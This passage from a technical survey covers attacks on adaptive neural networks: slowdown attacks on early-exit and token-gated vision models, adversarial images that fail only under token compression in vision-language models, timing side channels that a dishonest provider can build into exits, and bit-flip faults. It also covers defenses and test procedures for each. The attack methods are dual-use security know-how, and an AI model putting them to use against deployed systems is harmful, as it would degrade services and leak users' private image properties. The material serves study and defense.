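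Adversarial training also helped against SlowFormer's patch. In Goyal and colleagues' comparison, the patch removed 34 percent of A-ViT's computational savings with this training, down from 100 percent without it. They list the model as ViT-S, but its operation counts of 0.87 to 1.26 billion suggest a smaller transformer.

### Filtering and detection

An input filter is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the network processes the image. DefQ, a filter designed for early-exit networks, uses modified JPEG compression to discard the frequencies DeepSloth tends to alter. It restored early-exit rates to at least 85 percent on three networks.

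A filter may only work until the attacker takes it into account. In the GateDrain experiments, Gu and colleagues tested 12 filter settings, including JPEG compression, median filtering, and random resizing. The best setting cut the share of images sent to the cloud from 99.9 to 85.6 percent when the attacker ignored the filter. Once the attacker allowed for it, the share returned to at least 99.8 percent under every setting. These were general-purpose filters on a device-and-cloud system, so the result doesn't directly test DefQ, but it casts doubt on whether compression alone would stop a determined attacker.

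The strongest filter settings also lowered the small network's accuracy on unaltered images by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of them sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points. Images already close to the threshold are the most likely to be affected, because a small drop in the network's confidence is enough to send them to the cloud.

A defense can also look for suspicious use without altering the images. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose images continue past the early exits more often than the images used to set the thresholds. This could catch a sustained attack, but a camera moved outdoors in winter could produce much the same pattern. Blocking flagged users, or giving them only early answers, would then fail honest users just when their images have become harder. An attacker could also avoid being flagged by altering only some images.

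### Capping the work

A cap limits how much work the system accepts, without having to decide whether an image is malicious. Yehezkel and colleagues set a limit on the number of tokens in each transformer block, equal to the average number that held-out images use there. When an image exceeds the limit, the model drops the extra tokens, either at random or according to a confidence measure. Goyal and colleagues compare the results of the confidence-based version, with operations in billions:

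| Method | Unaltered images, no cap | Attacked, no cap | Attacked, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 3.10 | 4.20 | 3.17 |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 2.36 |
| A-ViT | 3.70 | 4.60 | 3.95 |

The cap brings computation nearly back to normal for ATS and AdaViT. Yehezkel and colleagues report that it doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images. However, a limit set at the average takes tokens away from every image that needs more than the average, and an adaptive network is supposed to do extra work on those images. A small loss of accuracy on them might not show in the overall figure. A builder should measure accuracy separately on the images that reach the limit, and could set the limit at, say, the 95th percentile instead, which would allow more computation in the worst case.

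A method such as ToMe or DynamicViT, which always removes a fixed number of tokens, has the strictest cap of all.

A cap must also take effect before the computation it is meant to limit. Many object detectors propose thousands of boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates, and several attacks create false boxes to add to this work. In one evaluation described in Gu and colleagues' survey, lowering the maximum number of final detections from 300 to 10 reduced the number of boxes reported under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. But the detector applied this limit after comparing the boxes, so it didn't reduce the work of comparing them. The equivalent mistake in an early-exit network would be to run every layer and then discard answers that took too long.

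GateDrain proposes a set of admission rules for shared servers, called Bounded Escalation. The rules limit how many images each user can send to the cloud in a given period. Users who have logged in get reserved space in the queue and go first. An optional cap limits the combined total from all users who haven't logged in. If the server refuses an image, the user gets the small network's answer, which the device has already computed.

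The table shows simulated results for an attacker who spreads requests across 250 accounts. Latencies are 99th percentiles for images the cloud accepted, and the last two columns cover only honest users.

| Rules | Latency, logged-in users | Latency, all honest users | Refused, users not logged in | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% | 89.7% |
| Limit per user only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% | – |
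| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% | 89.5% |
| With the total cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% | 85.5% |

A per-user limit fails because each of the 250 accounts stays below it. Giving logged-in users priority protects them but leaves everyone else waiting. The total cap fixes the delay for both groups by refusing more than half of the images that honest users without a login try to send to the cloud.

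The accuracies are estimated from each network's answers to unaltered images. The total cap protects the server and lowers average accuracy by only 4.2 points, but the average includes many images that never needed the cloud, and the loss falls largely on honest users' hard images. Users without a login submit 52 percent of honest images, their devices try to send 46 percent of those to the cloud, and the server refuses 52.1 percent of these. About 12 percent of all honest images therefore get the small network's answer instead of the large one's. Accuracy on those images must fall by roughly 34 points to lower the average by 4.2 points.

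At this setting, a total cap alone did nearly as well as all the rules together, with a latency of 97 ms for logged-in users and about the same share of refusals. The other rules matter more when the cap is loose. When the server accepted up to 32 images per second from users without a login, logged-in users waited 1,623 ms with the cap alone but 76 ms with all the rules.

### What remains untested

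Three recent reviews of this research differ in scope. *SoK* (2025), presented at USENIX Security, groups attacks on the efficiency of adaptive systems by whether they increase the computation per input, the number of repetitions or the number of outputs passed to later stages. In their survey, Gu and colleagues argue that this approach measures extra work inside the model but not whether the surrounding system fails. Goyal and colleagues cover only vision transformers, mainly SlowFormer and DeSparsify.

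The biggest gap is in testing the defenses. Gu and colleagues found no defense shown to limit an attack's effects across a whole multi-stage system. Few studies let the attacker adapt to the defense. The GateDrain tests did so for filters, and also varied the attacker's accounts and timing against Bounded Escalation with its total cap. Latency for logged-in users stayed at 72 to 73 ms against those variations, but the tests didn't let the attacker optimise the images, accounts and timing together.

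Goyal and colleagues report that studies of token gates usually count operations and seldom measure energy, memory or latency with the defense running. They also found no defense with a proven limit on how many extra tokens an attack can force the model to keep. A hard cap can provide such a limit, but a trained defense can't yet. Few studies have tested attacks on token gates by someone who doesn't know the method, or attacks that use a printed patch in front of a real camera.

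Independent replication is also rare. When other researchers re-examined four attacks on object detectors, the attacks didn't transfer between model versions or sizes, and two universal patches failed on a different dataset. Gu and colleagues found only isolated attempts to reproduce other kinds of slowdown attack. The published results for exits and token gates may depend on the networks, thresholds and images in each study, so builders need to repeat the tests on the network they will use.

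## Testing for adversarial errors, privacy leaks and hardware faults

Most attacks on image classifiers are designed to cause wrong answers rather than extra computation, and exits and gates could make such attacks easier or harder.

*Triple Wins* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared multi-exit networks with the original static networks, defending both against altered images. The multi-exit networks were more accurate, resisted attacks better and used over 30 percent less computation, so adding exits doesn't have to make a network easier to fool. But the result is weak evidence about ordinary networks with exits added, because the networks tested had defenses against attack.

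Haque and Yang (2023) tested how well attacks transfer between adaptive and static networks in *Dynamic Neural Network Is All You Need*, using three models and two datasets. Images altered to fool an adaptive network also fooled static networks more often than images altered to fool a static network fooled adaptive ones. Testing an adaptive network only with images altered to fool its static backbone therefore tends to overestimate its robustness.

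### Attacking the exits and gates

An attack on the final classifier may have no effect on an early-exit network, because the network may stop before reaching that classifier. Suppose the network stops when its confidence reaches 0.9, and an attack changes the final answer from "cat" to "dog" but leaves the first exit at "cat" with a confidence of 0.95. The network stops at the first exit and answers correctly. A test that used only this attack would count the image as robust, although an attack on the first exit might have worked.

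To fool the first exit, an attacker must make a wrong class score highest and reach a confidence of 0.9. With two classes, the wrong class's score must lead by ln 9, or about 2.2, whereas any lead fools a static network. However, the attacker can instead push the first exit's confidence below 0.9 and fool the second exit, or keep every early exit below the threshold and fool the last one. If a network has six exits, the attacker can succeed by fooling any one of them in this way.

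A tester should therefore attack each exit separately, then the average loss over all exits, then the network with its stopping rule in place. An image counts as robust only if the network's answer stays right under every attack:

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i min_a correct(x_i, a)

Here correct(x_i, a) is 1 if the network classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, among images the network normally classifies correctly, attacking the first exit fools it on 30 percent, attacking the last exit fools it on 25 percent, and both attacks succeed on 10 percent. At least one attack then succeeds on 45 percent, so robust accuracy on these images is 55 percent. Testing only the last exit would have given 75 percent.

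Testers should also attack the gates directly, using the smooth version of each gate from training. A fairer test of the Foveated Dynamic Transformer would do the same. Haque and Yang also designed an attack on the adaptive mechanism, to measure the risk it adds.

### Failures that appear only under token compression

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and passes them to a language model along with a question. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, uses 576 tokens per image, and compression methods drop or merge many of them to save time. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found altered images that the model interprets correctly with all its tokens but incorrectly after compression.

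Zhang and colleagues first added random noise to images from POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains. The noise reduced accuracy more when the open models LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL kept fewer tokens. Forcing the models to keep the tokens they would have chosen on the clean image restored most of the lost accuracy, so the noise had reduced accuracy mainly by changing which tokens were kept. Cha and colleagues saw a similar effect with ToMe in image classifiers.

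The attack exploits this by altering only the regions that the model ranks as least important, to raise their ranking. Compression then discards tokens the model needs, whereas an uncompressed model can still use the rest of the image. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on POPE with FastV, a compressor that acts after the language model's second layer and drops the image tokens receiving the least attention from the last token of the question. Accuracy is 97.8 percent with no attack and no compression.

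| Tokens kept | Unaltered, compressed | Attacked, all tokens | Attacked, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 90.0% | 60.5% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 92.3% | 47.6% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 92.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 96.5% | 15.9% |

When the compressed model keeps half of the tokens, the attack lowers its accuracy by 35 points. Compression at this setting lowers accuracy by only 2.6 points on unaltered images, so a builder who tested only on these would see little cause for concern.

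Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect as a compression sensitivity gap:

gap = (attacked accuracy / clean accuracy, all tokens) − (attacked accuracy / clean accuracy, compressed)

At 20 percent of tokens, the gap is 0.94 − 0.41 = 0.53. The average over three models, three benchmarks and three compressors was 0.48, compared with 0.02 for random noise. Ordinary attacks target the uncompressed model and ruined its answers too, so their gap was often negative. One of them cut LLaVA's accuracy on POPE to 12 percent with all tokens and 13 percent with compression. These models are therefore easy to fool with or without compression. The new attack is particularly dangerous because an image can pass a test with all tokens, then fail on a busy server that has reduced the number of tokens to keep up.

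The attacker in these experiments knows the model and the compression settings, and can change each pixel by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the limit in the GateDrain tests. A version of the attack without this knowledge produced an average gap of 0.30, but it made a much more visible change by adding a border that covered about 30 percent of the image patches, with no limit on the border's pixels. The defenses either helped little or had serious drawbacks. Hiding the regions that LLaVA ranked as most important cut the gap from 0.58 to 0.16, but it also lowered the compressed model's accuracy on unaltered images from 84 to 66 percent.

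### Smaller changes and less knowledge

Two papers from September 2026 study attackers who can access only the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into tokens. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, start with questions that LLaVA-1.5 answers correctly both with and without token compression. They count a compression-specific failure for each altered image that the model still answers correctly about with all tokens but incorrectly after compression.

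The attack caused such failures on an average of 20.35 percent of questions and made the uncompressed model fail on 6.92 percent. It used one altered image for all four compressors and for budgets from 192 tokens down to 32. With the compressor VisionZip, failures on POPE rose from 7.6 percent at 192 tokens to 27.0 percent at 32.

To test whether the choice of tokens caused the failures, Li and colleagues took images altered by an older attack and swapped a few kept tokens for discarded ones, without changing the image or the number of tokens. Swapping 7.5 percent of the tokens restored the right answer in 42.0 percent of failures when the swaps were chosen using the correct answer, and in 17.4 percent when they were random. The difference shows that it matters which tokens are kept. The success of random swaps suggests that the model got many of these images only narrowly wrong. Their defense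 prefers tokens that rank highly across several shifted copies of the image. It greatly weakened the attack, but an attacker who took the defense into account regained some of the effect.

In *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) present an attack that limits pixel changes to 2/255, which is hard to see. It reduces the encoder's attention to the 64 most important tokens while barely changing their content. They tested the attack on LLaVA-1.5, using four sets of 1,000 questions that the model could answer with the image but not with a black square in its place. The table averages accuracy over the four sets and four compressors.

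| Tokens kept | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| 192 | 90.1% | 84.5% |
| 64 | 83.0% | 73.7% |
| 16 | 57.6% | 41.9% |

The attack lowers accuracy by 3.5 points with all tokens and by about 16 points with 16 tokens, so compression makes the attack more damaging. But reducing the tokens to 16 lowers accuracy by almost 36 points even without an attack. The damage also depends on the compressor. At 192 tokens, the attack lowers accuracy on questions about text in images by 24 points with PruMerge, which merges tokens, and by 6 points with VisionZip. These tests refill all 576 positions with copies of the remaining tokens, so they measure the effect of losing information in a model that doesn't run any faster.

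### A pruning rule that sometimes helps

Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. (MLLMs, or multimodal large language models, include the vision-language models discussed here.) They propose that image tokens poorly matched to the text confuse the language model, so removing them should reduce false statements about the image. Their method drops image tokens that no token in the second half of the text attends to strongly. It does this in the middle layers, after image and text information has mixed.

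The table gives accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to expose false statements about images. PDrop is a compressor that removes tokens in several stages.

| Pruning rule | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 52.7% |
| FastV | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| PDrop | 56.5% | 48.3% |
| Gu, Cui and colleagues' rule | 60.5% | 51.7% |

The new rule beat the other two compressors on both models, but it beat the unpruned model only on Qwen2.5-VL, by 0.75 points, or fewer than ten of HallusionBench's roughly 1,100 questions. The rule had a clearer effect on image descriptions. The share that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 23.4 to 15.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.6 to 25.4 percent for LLaVA-OneVision. However, a model can also score well on this measure when it has less image information. A compressor that removes all image tokens partway through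 had the lowest share on Qwen2.5-VL, at 14.6 percent, but its accuracy on HallusionBench was only 43.5 percent.

The rule also lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, from 861 to 753, compared with 799 under FastV. Small letters need many tokens, and the rule removed more of them than FastV did.

### Where the results conflict

The attack papers use different measures, but this can't explain much of the spread in their results. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly with all tokens, and 800 of those correctly after compression. On attacked images, it answers 850 correctly with all tokens, including 760 of the 800, and 600 after compression, all of them among the 760. Zhang and colleagues' gap is 850/900 − 600/800 = 19 percentage points. Li and colleagues' failure rate is 160/800 = 20 percent, where 160 is how many of the 760 questions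 the model gets wrong after compression. Yan and colleagues divide the same 160 by 760, which gives 21 percent.

The attacks, compressors and token budgets make a bigger difference:

| Work | What the attacker can access | Tokens kept | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Model and compression settings | 20% after an early layer | Gap of 48% |
| Li and colleagues | Vision encoder | 32 to 192 of 576 | Failures on 20% |
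| Yan and colleagues | Vision encoder | Enough for 80% of normal accuracy | Failures on 22% |
| Gu, Cui and colleagues | No attack in these tests | Most, until the middle layers | +0.8 and −0.9 points |

The results of Zhang and colleagues' attack varied widely with the test setting. In their tests, it had an average gap of 48 percent. When Li and colleagues ran it against VisionZip and VisPruner, it caused compression-specific failures on only 2 to 4 percent of questions. This is probably because these compressors choose tokens from the vision encoder's output, while the attack targets attention inside the language model. In Yan and colleagues' tests, which used much smaller pixel changes, it caused failures on 15.7 percent of questions.

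The July result on ordinary images is compatible with the attack results. Gu, Cui and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that FastV and PDrop can do harm, as both methods lowered accuracy on HallusionBench. Gu, Cui and colleagues' own rule leaves 65 percent of the original work on image tokens, added up over all layers, while FastV in Zhang and colleagues' main setting leaves about 25 percent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar models, compressing to 10 percent of tokens after layer 10 instead of layer 2 cut the gap from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.3. Removing tokens later therefore seems to help, as it did in Cha and colleagues' classifiers, but it saves less computation.

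Gu, Cui and colleagues use attention to find harmful tokens, but the three attacks succeed by manipulating it, so attention may not be a safe guide to which tokens matter. The main tests in the attack papers don't include the July rule, so we don't know whether it would resist such an attack. A builder who wants to use the rule should attack its token ranking directly, then run each altered image both with all tokens and at every token budget the system might use under load.

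### What the exit and the response time reveal

An image that leaves at the first exit gets its answer sooner, so anyone who can time the response can estimate which exit it used. Because the exit depends on the image, the response time leaks information about the image. In CalexNet's tests, images of trees and vehicles tended to leave early, so a fast answer made it more likely that the image belonged to one of those classes.

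How much an observer learns depends on how differently two groups of images use the exits:

P(property | exit) = P(exit | property) × P(property) / P(exit)

Suppose 10 percent of photographs show a child. If 30 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest leave at the third exit, an image that leaves there has a 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.18) = 14 percent chance of showing a child, so the observer has learned very little. If the shares are instead 80 and 5 percent, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64 percent.

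Akinsanya and Brennan were the first to demonstrate leaks of this kind, in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (2024). Their attacker is another customer of the same service, who times responses to learn about someone else's input. Akinsanya and Brennan also report in *FedLeaks* (2026) that some adaptive networks don't leak this way, but that an attacker who can influence a network's training can make the leak worse.

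*Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a dishonest cloud provider that supplies the network and runs it but can't see the images or the answers. Before delivery, the provider trains the network to send images with a chosen property to a particular exit. It does this by changing how confident each exit is on those images, while the network still does its normal job. The provider then only has to time each request to infer whether the image has that property.

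Tian and colleagues used timing to identify the right exit for 99.6 percent of images on a desktop GPU, where the six exits of a VGG-16 took between 0.41 and 1.96 ms and were at least 0.28 ms apart. They also ran the network in a trusted execution environment, which uses hardware to hide data from the machine's owner. The network ran more slowly there, so the exits were further apart in time and accuracy rose to 99.9 percent. Both tests used dedicated machines, and on a shared server, batching and other users' requests would make the exit times harder to tell apart.

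The table gives results for four of the ten properties tested. Precision is the share of flagged images that have the property, and recall is the share of images with the property that the provider flags.

| Property | Images that have it | Precision, ordinary network | Precision, altered network | Recall, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child (faces) | 16.4% | 18.5% | 97.3% | 61.1% |
| Young man (faces) | 13.6% | 20.5% | 93.2% | 80.7% |
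| Greyscale (CIFAR-10) | 10.0% | 25.8% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Fibroadenoma (tissue samples) | 11.4% | 16.8% | 45.2% | 78.2% |

Among 1,000 faces, 164 would show children. The provider would flag about 103 faces, and 100 of those would show children. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.73 across all ten properties, compared with 0.25 for the best method on an ordinary network. An ordinary network's exits revealed little about most of these properties, so deliberate manipulation seems to be the main risk for properties unrelated to the network's task. The class label is at risk even without manipulation, because an exit's confidence depends directly on it. Tian and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which an observer inferred the predicted class from the exit without altering the network.

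A normal acceptance test would probably miss the manipulation. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points and rose in the face-recognition tests. The speedup from early exits barely changed for eight of the ten properties, although it fell from 2.89 to 2.18 times for fibroadenoma. The risk remains when users add their own exits to the provider's backbone. With a manipulated VGG-16, precision was still at least 64 percent in both tests of this setup.

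### Hiding the exit

Tian and colleagues tested two defenses. In the first, an image that clears the threshold exits with probability p and otherwise continues. In the second, the network adds a random amount of dummy computation before answering. Both made the attack less accurate as the randomness increased, but they also reduced the speedup.

If the network holds every answer until the slowest exit would have finished, an observer who sees only response times cannot tell which exit it used. This gives up the latency gain, but the network can still save energy if the processor sits idle while it waits. A compromise is to release answers at only two fixed times, which reveals at most 1 bit per image, compared with at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits for six exits. A provider that can also measure power use might still detect when the computation stopped. A network that does the same work on every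 image, such as one using ToMe, does not leak information through its choice of exit.

To test for a leak, a builder needs held-out images labelled with the sensitive properties. The builder records each image's exit and response time, trains a simple classifier to predict each property from those two values, and compares the classifier's precision with the property's overall frequency. A manipulated network should be easy to detect, because most images with the property leave at one exit. But the test covers only the properties the builder labelled.

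### Bit flips that change the answer or the exit

A network's weights are stored in memory as bits, and radiation, low voltage or worn-out cells can flip them. The damage depends on which bit flips. If 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. With 8-bit integers the range is smaller, but flipping the sign bit still turns 20 into −108.

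Such a fault can change a static network's answer, and in an early-exit network it can also change where the network stops. In the example below, the threshold is 0.8 and the first score is for the image's correct class.

| Fault | Scores at the exit | Confidence | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | Stops with the right answer |
| Lowers the first score | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67 | Continues and does more work |
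| Raises the second score | 4, 6, 1 | 0.88 | Stops with a wrong answer |

A very large weight can also make the confidence "not a number", the value software uses for undefined results. Any comparison with this value is false, so the outcome depends on how the programmer wrote the exit rule. The network continues if the rule is "stop if confidence is at least 0.8", but stops and returns a meaningless answer if the rule is "continue if confidence is below 0.8". Checking for undefined values before applying the rule avoids the problem.

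A fault's location determines how many images it can affect. In the earlier network, where 50, 30 and 20 percent of images leave at the three exits, a fault after the second exit can affect only the last 20 percent, while the same fault in a static network would affect every image. A fault in the first layer can affect all images in either network. A fault in the first exit's classifier leaves the full model's answers unchanged, so a test that checks only the last layer would miss it.

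The usual protection against hardware faults is to run two copies of a computation and compare the results, or three and take a vote, which doubles or triples the work. The extra work is especially unattractive on chips that use approximate arithmetic to save energy. Adding exits to a network takes less computation because they provide several answers from one run. *MENDNet* (Kundu, Haque and colleagues) combines a multi-exit network with estimates of its uncertainty to detect and limit memory faults while the network is running, whereas existing methods tend to interrupt the network or slow it down.

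Exits often disagree without any fault, as they did in Jazbec and colleagues' MSDNet, so disagreement on a single image isn't enough to raise an alarm. A sudden change in how often exits disagree across many images would be better evidence of a fault, although a change in the weather could also cause one. Running a few stored images with known outputs at regular intervals can separate the two causes, because the weather can't affect stored images.

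An attacker can also flip bits on purpose, choosing those that do the most damage. *Aegis* (2023) describes a defense that adds exits throughout the network and picks q of them at random for each image. The network stops at the first selected exit whose confidence clears its threshold, or at the last if none does. Fixed exits can stop basic attacks, but an attacker who knows about them may plan around them. A small q makes the exit harder to predict but increases the chance that no selected exit is confident. If each exit were confident on 70 percent of images, independently of the others, none of the selected exits would be confident on 30 percent of images with q = 1 and 2.7 percent with q = 3. Real exits tend to have low confidence on the same images, so the figure for q = 3 would be higher.

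A builder can measure resilience by injecting faults as follows.

1. Flip randomly chosen bits in the shared layers, the exits, the gates and the stored thresholds, keeping separate results for each.
2. Run the same images before and after each flip, and record the answer, the exit and the computation used.
3. Report how often the answer changes, how often only the exit changes, and how often the output is undefined.
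4. Repeat the test on a static network stored at the same precision.

A hardware fault test that checks only the network's answers would miss faults that make the network run longer. A network with 10 million 8-bit weights has 80 million bits, too many to test one by one, so testers have to flip a random sample. If 12 of 1,000 random flips cause serious errors, the true rate is probably between about 0.6 and 2.1 percent. Random sampling estimates the risk from accidental faults but not from an attacker, who would look for the most damaging bits.

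Exits, gates and thresholds are also small enough to protect with extra copies. A one-layer exit with 512 inputs and 100 classes has 51,200 weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Two spare copies would add less than 1 percent to the memory needed for weights, and a vote among the three would correct any fault confined to one copy.
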